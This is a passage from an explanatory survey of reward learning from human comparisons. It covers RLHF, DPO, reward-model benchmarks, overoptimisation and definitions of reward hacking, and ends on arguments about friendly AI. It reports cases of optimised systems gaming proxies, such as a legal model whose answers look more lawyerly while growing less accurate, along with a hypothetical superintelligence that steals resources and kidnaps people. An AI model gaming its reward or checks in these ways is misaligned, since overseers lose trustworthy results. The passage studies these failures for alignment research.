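Most later work has avoided human raters because they are expensive. *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions* (2026) notes that most preference research in robotics uses the true reward to generate the answers. *PB²* (2025), for example, uses a simulated teacher that picks the clip with the higher true return and answers at random when the two returns are close.

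These experiments test how much a learner can get out of comparisons. *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen, Ouhamma and Kamgarpour, 2025) reports results competitive with training on the true reward from a small number of comparisons. *OPRIDE* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reports strong performance on simulated robot-arm tasks with as few as ten comparisons.

Yang and colleagues need so few questions because they choose them carefully. They train several reward models on the answers so far, use each model to estimate the value of different courses of action, and ask about the pair for which the models' estimates differ most. This focuses the questions on finding the best policy, as the garden robot does when it asks only whether c is above 10.

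A synthetic rater is programmed with the true utility function. Apart from any noise the researchers add, its answers are free of the habits and misunderstandings that make people's answers hard to interpret.

Bakshi and Bose (2026), in *Goodhart in the Planner*, used answers from people. Their robot plans as it moves. At each step it starts from a policy that imitates earlier behaviour, simulates 256 random variations on that policy's plan, scores each one, and acts on an average weighted towards the best. Only the scorer changes between comparisons, so any difference in results between a learned scorer and a perfect one is due entirely to the reward.

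On HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, the imitating policy alone earned 412. With a gentle search, the perfect scorer raised this to 884, while a scorer trained on 2,000 comparisons by crowd workers raised it to 480, about 14% of the perfect scorer's gain. On Hopper, the one-legged robot, the policy earned 575 with the perfect scorer and 468 with the learned one. The crowd workers' answers matched the true ranking on 73% of the HalfCheetah pairs and 64% of the Hopper pairs.

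Better answers weren't enough to fix this. Bakshi and Bose labelled clips of a robot arm opening a drawer themselves, without knowing which clip had scored higher, and matched the true ranking on about 97% of the pairs they could decide. With 300 of these labels and a gentle search, the arm opened the drawer every time. But it scored 851, the same as when it gave every plan equal weight and ignored the scorer, while a perfect scorer reached 1,090. (Searching harder against the learned scorer made things much worse, which is an example of overoptimisation.)

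*MAPL* (2026) had more success with walking robots. It learned rewards from 500 pairs of trajectories with the help of the language model GPT-5-mini. Policies trained on these rewards did at least as well as policies trained on carefully tuned expert rewards in every scenario, and better on some terrains. The measure of success was how closely the robot kept to the commanded speed, which is one of the easiest parts of walking to score. The result is therefore stronger evidence that learning rewards saves designers' time than that it can capture what they couldn't have written down.

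These experiments differ in their tasks, their raters and how the robot uses the reward, so they don't give a single figure for how much performance the robot loses when the true reward is hidden. The loss ranges from none to nearly total. It tends to be small when short clips clearly show what matters, and large when the size of a reward matters or success depends on something that happens much later.

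### Training language models on comparisons

There is usually no hidden score to look up for a chatbot's advice or a summary of a novel. Reinforcement learning from human feedback uses the same procedure anyway. A person compares two responses to the same prompt, a reward model learns to predict such choices, and an algorithm such as PPO trains the language model to earn more predicted reward. As *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) explains, training also includes a penalty for moving away from a reference model, which is usually the language model as it was before this stage. The policy π maximises

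average reward − λ · average of log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) )

where x is the prompt, y is the response, π_ref is the reference model and λ (often written β) sets the strength of the penalty.

Direct preference optimisation skips the separate reward model. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) gives the derivation:

1. For any reward function r, the policy that maximises the expression above is π\*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/λ) / Z(x), where Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1.
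2. Solving for the reward gives r(x, y) = λ log( π\*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) + λ log Z(x).
3. The Bradley-Terry formula uses only the difference between the rewards of two responses to the same prompt. Z(x) is the same for both, so it cancels.
4. What remains is a formula for the person's choices that contains only the policy and the reference model. Training can therefore adjust the policy directly to fit the comparisons.

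Suppose people prefer response A to response B 73% of the time, so A's reward is higher by 1, and λ is 0.5. The best policy multiplies the reference model's odds of A over B by exp(1/0.5), or about 7.4. If the reference model was equally likely to write either response, the new model writes A in about 88% of the cases where it writes one of the two.

The step from policy to reward is the same one that maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning uses to infer a reward function from a person's behaviour, except that here the policy is the machine's.

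*Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), which introduced the method of that name, reports that it matches or outperforms existing methods with almost no tuning. A later comparison in *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) suggests that the choice between direct preference optimisation and PPO with a reward model makes little difference if both are done well. The starting model in that comparison averaged 54.1 on nine tests. The best PPO run with a reward model scored somewhat above the 60.3 that direct preference optimisation had achieved with a model of the same family.

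Direct preference optimisation still relies on the Bradley-Terry formula and on people's choices, so it makes training simpler but leaves the utility function just as unknown. Both methods also assume transitive preferences, so they can't represent a group in which majorities prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A.

### People, models and rubrics as judges

For *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), OpenAI chose labellers with a screening test, gave them detailed instructions for each task, and answered their questions in a shared chat room. Even so, two labellers agreed on which response was better 72.6% of the time. Labellers in a separate group, who had produced none of the training data, agreed 77.3% of the time. In the earlier *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), labellers agreed with each other 72% of the time. Their agreement with researchers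 ranged from about 65%, for the hardest comparisons and least skilled labellers, to about 85%.

A figure like 73% has two quite different explanations. Suppose every pair has a right answer, and each labeller independently finds it with probability q. Two labellers agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

q² + (1 − q)² = 0.73

which gives q ≈ 0.84. In that case labellers are fairly reliable, and asking several of them removes most of the mistakes. But suppose instead that nobody makes mistakes, and 84% of people really do prefer one response while 16% prefer the other. Agreement is again 73%, and taking the majority answer overrules the minority every time. The summarisation project found that combining three labellers' answers raised agreement with researchers from 72% to 77%, which fits either explanation.

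Language models now do much of this judging. They cost less than people and can explain their choices. DeepSeek, for example, had an earlier model pick the more helpful response in each training pair. *Beyond Length Scaling* (2026) compares three designs that researchers use: networks that output a single number, models that write out their reasoning before judging, and models that judge against a rubric.

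A rubric is a list of written criteria. For a medical question, the criteria might be that the response mentions the main side effects and tells the patient when to see a doctor. Rubrics grew out of earlier practice with human labellers. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) describes one proposal to have labellers make a separate judgement on each of several rules, and another to have a language model produce the feedback from the rules.

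Written criteria make the judge's standards easier to inspect, and designers can correct them without collecting thousands of new comparisons. But writing the criteria brings back the difficulty of writing a reward function. A rubric can omit drug interactions, just as Alice's reward function omitted lava. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) counts the ways rubrics lead judges to pick the wrong response, and tries giving the judge a written guide to evaluation instead.

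### How accurate reward models are

The first widely used test of reward models, *RewardBench* (2024), asks which of two responses is better, so guessing gets 50%. RewardBench 2 is harder. For most of its 1,865 prompts, the model has to find the one good response out of four, so guessing gets 25%. Malik and colleagues tested over 100 reward models, and the best averaged 84.1%:

| Domain | How the builders decided what was right | Best overall model |
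|---|---|---|
| Factual accuracy | Two language models had to agree | 84.6% |
| Precise instructions | A program checked | 66.3% |
| Mathematics | Majority vote among answers, then a check by hand | 77.6% |
| Safety | Rubrics and human annotators | 96.7% |
| Staying on topic | The wrong responses were off topic by design | 98.4% |
| Several right answers | A check by hand | 81.2% |

The weakest result is for instructions that a few lines of code can check perfectly, such as answering without the letter "u". Designers can use a verifiable reward for these instead of a learned one.

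The table also shows that the builders mostly avoided questions of taste. They wanted right answers that people wouldn't dispute, which makes the test cleaner but leaves out much of what reward models are for. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) tests cases where the right answer depends on who is asking. The best model, Gemini-3-Flash, didn't score above 76% in any domain. Larger models weren't reliably better. A 7-billion-parameter reward model beat a 20-billion-parameter one from the same series in all three domains.

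A reward model's benchmark score predicts how well it will choose among responses better than it predicts the results of training with it. Malik and colleagues had a language model write 16 responses to each prompt and let the reward model choose one. Across 113 reward models, the benchmark score had a correlation of 0.87 with the quality of the chosen responses. In training with PPO, the scores were useful for ruling out bad reward models but not much use for choosing among the rest, since models that scored anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 gave similar results. Some of the highest-scoring reward models did badly because they came from a different family of language models than the policy. Malik and colleagues conclude that a high benchmark score is necessary but not sufficient for good results with PPO.

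*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) gives one reason why. A benchmark measures accuracy on a fixed set of responses, many from other language models. In training, the reward model scores only what the current policy writes, and its accuracy on those responses can be quite different from its benchmark accuracy.

### Agreement with raters and utility

These percentages measure reward models' agreement with labels, not utility. The labels come from people, from other models or from a program that checks one narrow requirement. A reward model that reproduced all of its raters' misconceptions would score 100% on their labels.

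*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), an early language-model experiment, used the same pool of labellers for training and evaluation. The paper notes that a good result "does not show that those human evaluations capture what we really care about", and that the models had an incentive to exploit quirks in the way people labelled.

Accuracy also gives every comparison the same weight. Suppose a reward model ranks the answers in 1,000 pairs of medical answers and gets 50 pairs wrong, so its accuracy is 95%. Those errors do little harm if the two answers in each of the 50 pairs were almost equally good, but even one error could kill a patient if the choice was between a safe dose and a fatal one.

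The experiments give good reason to think that machines can learn useful policies from people's judgements when people can see what they are judging. For example, people can recognise a good backflip, although nobody had a formula for one. Christiano and colleagues trained a simulated robot to do backflips from 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour of a person's time.

Experiments provide much less evidence about cases where people can't tell good results from bad, such as a plan whose effects take ten years to appear. A hidden-score experiment needs a score, so researchers have mostly studied tasks whose results are easy to check. Christiano and colleagues removed a penalty for large torques from their robot tasks because a rater can't see torque in a video. This made the experiment a fair test of learning from what raters could see, but keeping the penalty in the hidden score would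 have shown how much worse a learner does when its raters can't see everything that matters.

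## What happens when a policy is optimised against a learned utility function

A policy affects which outcomes occur, and training moves it towards those that the learned utility function rates highest. These often include outcomes that the function overrates. An image classifier, by contrast, doesn't affect which pictures it is given, so a large error on one very rare picture hardly matters.

### One bad plan in 10,000

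Suppose a robot has 10,000 plans to choose from and an estimate of each one's utility. The estimate is exactly right for 9,999 plans, and the best of these is worth 1. The remaining plan is worth −100, but its estimate is 2.

The average error is 102/10,000, or about 0.01, but the robot picks the plan with the highest estimate, which is the bad one, so its regret is 101. If it were given plans at random, as a classifier is given pictures, it would get the bad one once in 10,000 times. Testing the estimate beforehand on 100 random plans would have had only a 1% chance of finding the bad plan.

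The opposite error would have done little harm. If the estimated utility of the best plan had been −100, the robot would have picked the second-best plan, which is probably almost as good.

The damage also depends on how hard the robot searches. Suppose the true values of the other plans are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The robot draws n plans at random and carries out the one with the highest estimate:

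| Plans searched (n) | Average estimate of the chosen plan | Average true utility |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.49 |
| 10 | 0.91 | 0.81 |
| 100 | 1.00 | −0.02 |
| 1,000 | 1.10 | −9.1 |
| 10,000 | 2.00 | −100 |

Searching ten plans is better than picking one at random, but searching 100 is worse, even though the estimated utility keeps rising. This is overoptimisation, and it can be hard to notice. A robot that searches 100 plans picks an excellent one 99% of the time, so a designer who watched a few dozen trials would probably see nothing wrong.

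### Low average error and high regret

Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, prove a bound that separates the two things that matter, which are how wrong the reward model is on its training data and how far the policy has moved away from that data:

|learned objective − true objective| ≤ C · √L

Here L is the reward model's average squared error on its training data. C is a coverage factor, equal to the root mean square, over the training data, of the ratio of each output's probability under the policy to its probability in the training data.

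In the example, L is 102²/10,000, so √L is 1.02. A policy that picks plans at random, just as the training data did, has C = 1. A policy that always picks the bad plan makes it 10,000 times more likely than it was in the data, so C = √(10,000²/10,000) = 100. The bound is then 102, which is exactly the gap between the estimate of 2 and the true value of −100. (Tang and colleagues assume rewards between 0 and 1, but this step works for any range.)

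The bound gives no guarantee for a policy that does things with no chance of appearing in the training data, because C is then infinite. Designers also can't measure L directly from people's comparisons, because L is defined using the true reward.

Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026), in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, ask how small an error can still allow a disaster. In their simplest model, the world has finitely many states, each with a value between 0 and 1. Designers approve an agent if its value function disagrees with theirs on at most a fraction β of the states. Cross and colleagues call the agent's function catastrophic if true value falls to its minimum as the agent gets better at optimising.

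One example is a railway junction with two switches and so four possible settings. Letting both trains go straight has a utility of 0.9, the two settings that divert one train have utilities of 0.7 and 0.4, and diverting both causes a crash, with a utility of 0. An agent that has the correct utilities for the first three settings but assigns the crash a utility of 1 will cause the crash, although it is wrong about only one setting.

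They prove that if people regard no state as perfect, and don't value all states equally, a catastrophic function can pass the test whenever the test allows even one wrong state. With 20 switches there are over a million settings, so even an error rate of one in a million is too high, and designers would need a function with no errors. If people do regard some states as perfect, and their values take at least three levels, a catastrophic function has to be wrong about one more state than the number of perfect states.

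The theorem shows that a catastrophic function can pass the test, but not that training is likely to produce one. A reward model trained on railway data would probably have learned that crashes are bad. The worry is about states that are as bad as a crash but look nothing like the training data.

### Omitted features

In the 10,000-plan example, the estimate is wrong about a single plan. Designers can also leave out something that matters in every plan, as the garden robot's programmers did when they set c to 0. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) worked out when this kind of omission leads to large losses.

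One example is a system that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of people's engagement, content diversity and community well-being, and utility is the sum of the four. Attention is limited, so the squares of the four numbers can't add up to more than 100. The designers can't easily measure diversity or well-being, so they reward only revenue and engagement.

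Suppose revenue and engagement start at 3 each, diversity and well-being start at 6 each, and nothing can fall below 0. Total utility, the sum of all four, is 18. If the system moves steadily towards more revenue and engagement, utility first rises to 20, when all four are at 5. It then falls to about 14.1, when revenue and engagement are at 7.07 and the other two are at 0. The proxy, the sum of revenue and engagement, rises throughout, from 6 to 14.1.

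Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that utility eventually falls below any level you care to name, whichever features the designers include, under these conditions:

- People want more of every feature, and every feature uses up some shared resource.
- Moving the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable. This is true, for example, if each extra unit of a feature matters less and less compared with what it uses up.
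- At least one omitted feature can get bad enough.
- The robot keeps optimising the same proxy until it reaches the maximum, or without limit if there is none.

The recommendation system's losses can't exceed 14.1 because well-being can't fall below 0. The garden robot's losses are also limited, since the owner loses only c each time it tramples the bed. The theorem is most worrying when an omitted feature has no lower limit, or when reaching that limit means people die.

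A learned reward function usually doesn't ignore a feature completely. Cross and colleagues report that Neth (2026) found the result insightful but pointed out that a proxy might respond to every feature and still be too simple. They then built a similar model and found a condition under which catastrophic proxies of this kind exist.

### Defining reward hacking

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe et al., 2022) gave the first formal definition of reward hacking, the problem that led DeepSeek to avoid learned reward models for mathematics and code. A proxy is hackable if switching from one policy to another can raise the proxy reward while lowering the true reward, and unhackable otherwise.

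"Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking" gives the example of a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1. If the designers reward only the attic, the proxy is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms. If they reward the attic and the bedroom, and the robot either always or never cleans each room, the proxy is unhackable.

But suppose the robot can also clean a room on only some days. A robot that cleans the attic nine days in ten and the kitchen every day has a proxy score of 0.9 and a true score of 1.9. If it instead cleans the attic every day and never cleans the kitchen, its proxy score rises to 1 and its true score falls to 1.

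Skalse and colleagues prove that when policies can randomise freely in a finite Markov decision process, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward function does, or is useless because it gives every policy the same score. The result also holds if we consider only near-optimal policies, or only nearly deterministic ones. But if the robot has a fixed, finite list of policies, useful unhackable proxies always exist.

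This is a very strict standard. A cleaning robot that fully optimised the reward for the attic and bedroom would clean both every day and get a true score of 2, higher than either of the policies that made the proxy hackable. Skalse and colleagues say that their definition is arguably too strict, and that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking".

*Correlated Proxies* (2024) proposes a definition of reward hacking closer to what most people would mean by the term. It starts with a base policy, such as typical human driving, under which the proxy and the true reward are correlated. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy. If the base policy in the 10,000-plan example is to choose at random, searching 100 plans is reward hacking and searching ten isn't.

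None of these definitions gives the likelihood of a disaster. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) gives conditions under which a sufficiently capable agent tends to cause one. The agent knows its environment well and maximises a fixed reward function that depends only on outcomes. The paper measures how many bits of information this function contains about what the designer wants, and argues that avoiding catastrophe would take an impractically large number.

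The argument depends on what a capable agent would do with the wrong goal. A robot that runs on an untrained neural network will fall over, which is useless but harmless. A superintelligent robot that maximised an arbitrary function of its camera images would rearrange the world to produce those images, and the result would probably be terrible for people. If this is right, a competent agent is dangerous unless its goal is almost exactly right. However, a reward model trained on human judgements is far from arbitrary, so the danger depends on how much information is enough to get the goal right. Marklund and colleagues acknowledge that most known examples of reward hacking are benign and that designers can typically fix them by changing the objective, whereas their theorem covers objectives that stay fixed. They also prove that limiting the agent's capabilities by the right amount avoids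 catastrophe and still produces something valuable, much as searching ten plans did.

### Measuring overoptimisation

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured overoptimisation in language models by using a 6-billion-parameter reward model as a synthetic rater. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses. They trained smaller proxy models on 90% of these labels, optimised policies against the proxies, and checked the results with the gold model.

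They tried reinforcement learning and best-of-n sampling, in which the language model writes n responses and the one with the highest proxy score is kept. They measured how far each policy had moved from the initial policy using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average log ratio used in the usual training penalty. For best-of-n, it is ln n − (n − 1)/n, or about 5.9 when n is 1,000.

With d as the square root of the divergence, the gold score followed these formulas:

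best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β ln d)

The constants α and β depend on the proxy. For best-of-n, the gold score peaks at d = α/(2β) and falls back to its starting value at twice that distance. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using data up to n = 1,000, then tested it successfully up to n = 60,000.

Larger proxies and more training data both raised the peak gold score, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. Larger policies gained less from optimisation than smaller ones, and their gold scores peaked at almost the same divergence.

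Random error in the proxy can't explain the decline. Suppose the proxy score is the gold score plus independent noise, and the gold score and the noise follow bell curves with the same spread. Then half of any increase in the proxy score is real and half is noise, so the gold score rises more slowly than the proxy score but never falls. For the gold score to fall, the proxy has to overestimate most where its score is high, as with the −100 plan.

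*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) similarly points out that a proxy that is wrong by the same amount everywhere does no harm, because it ranks outputs correctly. The paper also mentions theoretical work in which optimising an imperfect proxy can make true reward rise steadily, fall from the start, or fall and then recover, instead of rising and then falling.

Overoptimisation also occurs without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula for overoptimisation in reinforcement learning also fits methods such as direct preference optimisation, with GPT-4's judgements in place of a gold score. Correcting for response length did not reduce overoptimisation and may have made it worse.

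### How much more data helps

Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for the effect of more comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) propose one in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. They used a gold model with 70 billion parameters, proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. They tested each proxy on 128 new prompts with 8,192 responses each.

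If M is the number of comparisons and K is the divergence from the starting policy, their theory says that the highest achievable gain grows roughly like

√(min{ln M, K})

M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, so the data can't help the policy do better than picking the best of those. If response quality follows a bell curve, the best of m random responses is about √(2 ln m) standard deviations better than average. Divergence sets a similar limit, because a policy can't be very selective without moving away from where it started.

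The measurements fit this well. For the smallest proxy, a curve based on √(ln M) explained 99.2% of the variation in the peak gain. The pattern also held when random noise reversed about a third of the labels, though the fit was slightly worse.

More data therefore helps very slowly. On this curve, going from 300,000 comparisons to about 1.2 billion would bring the same improvement as going from 600 to 300,000. That estimate extrapolates far beyond the data. A curve based on ln M fits the smallest proxy almost as well, at 99.0%, and gives 150 million instead of 1.2 billion. The tests for the two larger proxies favour the first, slower curve, at least when the labels contain no noise.

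According to the theory, the divergence K at which designers should stop optimising grows in step with ln M, so ten times as much data allows only about 2.3 more units of divergence. For best-of-n, this means roughly ten times as many candidates.

Aouad and colleagues have not yet tested the rule with human judgements or by training a policy. Their theory also assumes that true rewards follow a bell curve, which all but rules out anything like the −100 plan. It describes how gains run out in ordinary use, but not how bad a rare error could be.

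### Recent failures in law and robotics

Some recent declines in performance have been much steeper than the gold-model experiments would suggest. *Better Call Reward* (2026) trained a model to answer legal questions, and its accuracy on 320 unseen examples fell by 43 percentage points. After training, the model got 141 questions wrong that it had previously answered correctly, and corrected only 4 of its earlier mistakes. Its answers had become longer, with more citations and legal jargon, and a score for how lawyerly they looked rose from 0.84 to 0.98.

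The decline began early in the planned 476 training steps. On a smaller test of 84 examples, accuracy fell from 50% after 15 steps to 33% after 45, while the proxy reward rose from −0.35 to −0.09.

Reward models can learn very simple quirks. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes one that had accidentally learned to give high scores to responses containing apologies. Training a policy against such a model makes apologies more common, because responses that contain them earn more reward. The policy can exploit the quirk in this way without understanding anything about the reward model.

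Visual reward models for robots have similar problems. *CriticHack* (2026) discusses one that gives credit when a robot handles the wrong object. It also reports that another has hidden weaknesses in the cases that optimisation makes more common. A good average score on recorded videos would therefore be poor evidence that a reward model is safe to train against.

### Are programmed rewards really known?

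A program that computes a score can also leave out something important. Skalse and colleagues describe a boat in a racing game that circled to collect bonus items instead of following the track. They also mention a simulated running robot that learned to cartwheel and did so much better than earlier policies that it broke the simulator. They cite experiments by Pan and colleagues (2022), who wrote proxy rewards by hand for nine settings and found reward hacking in five.

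Even changing only a language model's instructions can raise its score without improving its performance on the task. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* reports a case where such a change raised a model's score from 23.1% to 80.0%. The score measured how well the model's explanations matched the expected ones. The model had copied the expected wording but was no more precise at identifying defects.

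In cases like these, the designers know the reward function exactly, but they don't know whether it matches the utility function on behaviour nobody anticipated when writing it. A contest answer key leaves little room for such a mismatch, and a software test suite leaves much more.

Calling a reward "known" is misleading unless we say which learner it is for. The known-utility case requires a correct score for every outcome the learner reaches in training, and a more capable learner reaches more outcomes. A test suite that correctly scores a weak programmer's code may give wrong scores to a programmer that can find and exploit gaps in the tests, so the task can stop being a case of known utility even though the scorer hasn't changed.

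Programmed scorers still have an advantage over reward models because designers can read the rule, see why a bad program passed, and add a test that catches it. A reward model's mistakes are spread across millions or billions of parameters, and fixing one mistake may create another.

### Staying close to a trusted policy

The usual defence is the penalty on divergence from the starting policy. Suppose the robot initially picks among the 10,000 plans at random. With a penalty of strength λ, the best policy picks each plan with a probability proportional to exp(estimate/λ):

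| λ | Chance of the bad plan | Average true utility |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.04% | 0.54 |
| 0.2 | 7% | −6.2 |
| 0.1 | 96% | −96 |

The robot ends in disaster if the penalty is weak, but a strong penalty that keeps it safe also leaves it doing barely better than random choice, which is worth 0.49. The right strength depends on how bad the worst error is, which the designers don't know.

In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the penalty had the same effect on the gold score as stopping training early. At any given divergence, it raised the proxy score without measurably raising the gold score. They warn that this result may depend heavily on the training settings.

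A small divergence doesn't guarantee safety either. In *Better Call Reward*, the logged divergence was only about 0.007 when accuracy had fallen to 33%, although the divergence over whole answers was larger if the log averages over individual tokens. In the 10,000-plan example, a policy with a divergence of about 0.04 can choose the bad plan 1% of the time, which alone lowers average utility by 1.

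Cross and colleagues suggest quantilizers, which pick at random from the top fraction of actions instead of taking the best. If the robot picks at random from the 1,000 plans with the highest estimates, it has a 1 in 1,000 chance of choosing the bad one, and its average true utility is 0.85. This works much better than the penalty because it limits how much more likely any plan can become than it was under the starting policy. But if the robot picks from only the top 100 plans, the average is roughly zero. Designers therefore have to decide how selective to be, and they also need a starting policy that is safe to sample from.

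Every method that keeps a policy close to the starting policy limits the benefits of optimisation as well as the risks. Aouad and colleagues prove that when rewards follow a bell curve, a policy with divergence K from the starting policy can't improve on it by more than √(2K) standard deviations. With K = 2, the limit is 2 standard deviations, however good the reward model is.

### Ensembles and pessimism

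An ensemble is a set of reward models trained separately. Designers can use the lowest score that any member gives, so a plan is overrated only if every member overrates it. If three models each had a 1 in 10,000 chance of overrating a given plan, and their errors were independent, the chance that all three would overrate it would be one in a trillion.

But the errors usually aren't independent. *Rent-Seeking Language Models* (2026) cites earlier findings that ensemble members make correlated errors when they share pretraining, the initial training on large amounts of text. If all three models make the same mistake and rate the bad plan at 2, the lowest score is still 2. Ensembles built from different base models should do better, but those models may have learned from much the same text and the same raters.

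Pessimism means lowering the estimated utility wherever there is little evidence, which is why the cautious robot drove around the lava. Aouad and colleagues cite a theoretical result that a policy trained on the most likely reward function can fail where a pessimistic one succeeds, if the data cover the right behaviour. In the 10,000-plan example, pessimism helps if the robot has little data about the bad plan and recognises this. It fails if the robot is confidently wrong, for instance because raters saw the plan and mistook it for a good one. Pessimism can also make the robot avoid good plans just because they are unfamiliar.

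### Fresh feedback

Designers can also collect new judgements as the policy changes. In the 10,000-plan example, finding the bad plan would take about 5,000 random checks on average. But if the robot shows a person the plan it rates highest before carrying it out, she finds the problem on the first check. The robot then corrects its estimate and moves on to a plan worth 1. This works only if she can tell from the description that the plan is worth −100.

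*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, says that repeatedly retraining reward models on new human feedback slows overoptimisation, but each round helps less than the last. This retraining also takes a lot of people's time.

*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) instead retrains the reward model on the old comparisons as the policy changes, giving more weight to comparisons between responses that the current policy is likely to produce. This method did significantly better than standard methods on summarisation and chatbot tasks. It requires the probability that the original policy would produce each response, and it can't give the reward model information about kinds of response that the old data don't contain.

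*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses feedback to correct an existing proxy reward function. It proves that, under its assumptions, the best policy for the repaired reward function does no worse than a reference policy. This guarantee is useful, but it is weak if the reference policy is poor.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that regular updates can also solve the problem of omitted features, even if the designers can never list all of them at once. At each update, the designers choose the features that currently matter most relative to the resources they use. In the recommendation example, these are revenue and engagement at first, because both start at 3. Once all four features reach 5, the designers should stop the system.

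They also consider a robot that leaves every unmentioned feature exactly as it was. Gains in the proxy are then real gains, and combining this with regular updates eventually leads to the best possible state. But a robot can't easily leave a feature unchanged if nobody has told it that the feature matters.

Without that restriction, regular updates work only if the robot changes the world slowly enough for people to keep up, lets them change its objective, and never wastes resources. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the robot might destroy a great deal of something people value for a tiny gain in its proxy, switching it off immediately gives the best worst-case outcome.

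## The argument that friendly AI depends on this problem

Switching a robot off is safe, but it gives up everything people wanted the robot for. Some researchers argue that a very capable AI can be both safe and useful only if it learns what people want without having a correct score to train on. Their argument has five steps, which come from several authors:

1. A very capable AI will choose its actions for their consequences. Yudkowsky defended this in his 2013 conversation with Steinhardt and Amodei.
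2. What people want is too complex for anyone to write down. Soares (2015), in *The Value Learning Problem*, argues for this and draws on earlier work by Yudkowsky.
3. A reward signal is no substitute for writing it down. Dewey said this in his paper on value learners, and Soares repeats it in a footnote.
4. Such an AI therefore has to learn how to act without a given utility function. Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, in *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, say that people have no hope of specifying their values unless they build systems that can learn them from examples.
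5. Work on making AI more capable will not solve this problem unprompted. Yudkowsky held this view in 2013, while Steinhardt and Holden Karnofsky of the charity evaluator GiveWell argued against it.

Someone could accept the first four steps and reject the last. They would then agree that the problem is real but think the AI industry might solve it in the ordinary course of business.

### Choosing actions for their consequences

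Yudkowsky said in 2013 that a sufficiently powerful system will contain some process that compares many paths and picks one that leads to a certain result. He thought people might eventually build a question-answering machine without goals, but he guessed it would take 50 years longer than building a friendly AI. He expected AIs to help design their successors, and he didn't see how a machine without goals could do design work. Steinhardt and Amodei replied that compilers and similar tools already help programmers.

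Christiano has proposed a capable agent that doesn't judge actions by their consequences. *Superintelligence 21* quotes his description of an "approval-directed" agent, Arthur, who works for Hugh. Arthur estimates how highly Hugh would rate each possible action if he considered it at length, then takes the action with the highest expected rating. If Arthur plays chess, he makes the moves that Hugh thinks are good, which may not be the moves that win. Christiano accepted this drawback because he expected such an agent to be easier to define and more robust to errors. A commenter on the post thought its only advantage was that the agent would have no long-term plans, since it would care only about the rating of its next action.

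Arthur still faces an unknown-utility problem. Hugh doesn't have time to consider every action at length, so Arthur has to predict the ratings Hugh would give if he did. If Arthur learns from Hugh's hurried ratings, he may learn to pick actions that look good at a glance.

Abram Demski (2018), in *Policy Alignment*, suggests a different change. A value learner combines the owner's utility function with its own beliefs about what will happen. Demski's agent uses the owner's beliefs as well as her utility function. Leaving out some refinements, the two rules are:

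value learning: arg max over a of Σ P_robot(s | a) · U_owner(s)

policy alignment: arg max over a of Σ P_owner(s | a) · U_owner(s)

The sums run over possible outcomes s. P_owner(s | a) is the probability the owner would assign to s if the robot, knowing what it knows, took action a.

Suppose the robot could burn off the weeds beside the shed. This would save the owner 10 minutes of work, but a fire that spread would be as bad as losing 100 minutes. The robot thinks the fire has a 1% chance of spreading, and the owner thinks the chance is 50%. By the robot's beliefs, burning the weeds is worth 0.99 × 10 − 0.01 × 100 = 8.9 minutes, so a value learner lights the fire. By the owner's, it is worth 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 100 = −45 minutes, so a policy-aligned robot leaves the weeds alone.

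A commenter objected that an AI that knows the winning lottery numbers should buy the ticket, even if its owner, not knowing this, would rather it didn't. Demski answered that the owner would approve of the purchase if she thought the AI was reliable about lottery tickets, but wouldn't want it to act on its own confidence if she had good reason to think it unreliable.

Policy alignment also avoids having to separate people's beliefs from their values. Suppose the owner avoids the flowerbed because of wasps. She may think a sting is 50% likely and as bad as 18 extra minutes of walking, or 10% likely and as bad as 90. The expected loss is 9 minutes in both cases, so she takes the same routes, and a policy-aligned robot needs only this combination of belief and value. A bet about wasps would show which belief she holds, but Demski cites a result by Richard Jeffrey and Ethan Bolker that some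 of the ambiguity remains even if an observer knows every choice a person would make.

The robot still has to learn that combination from indirect evidence. Demski acknowledges that people's beliefs are probably incoherent, so the robot needs a model of human error for beliefs as well as wishes. Both proposals weaken the claim that a capable AI must pursue outcomes of its own choosing. However, they replace the question of which outcomes people want with the question of what people want the machine to do, and designers have no formula for either.

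### Writing down what people want

Soares imagines asking a superintelligent machine to find a process that removes cancer cells from a human body without harming the patient. Nothing in that goal stops the machine from stealing resources, filling the biosphere with robotic laboratories or kidnapping people for experiments.

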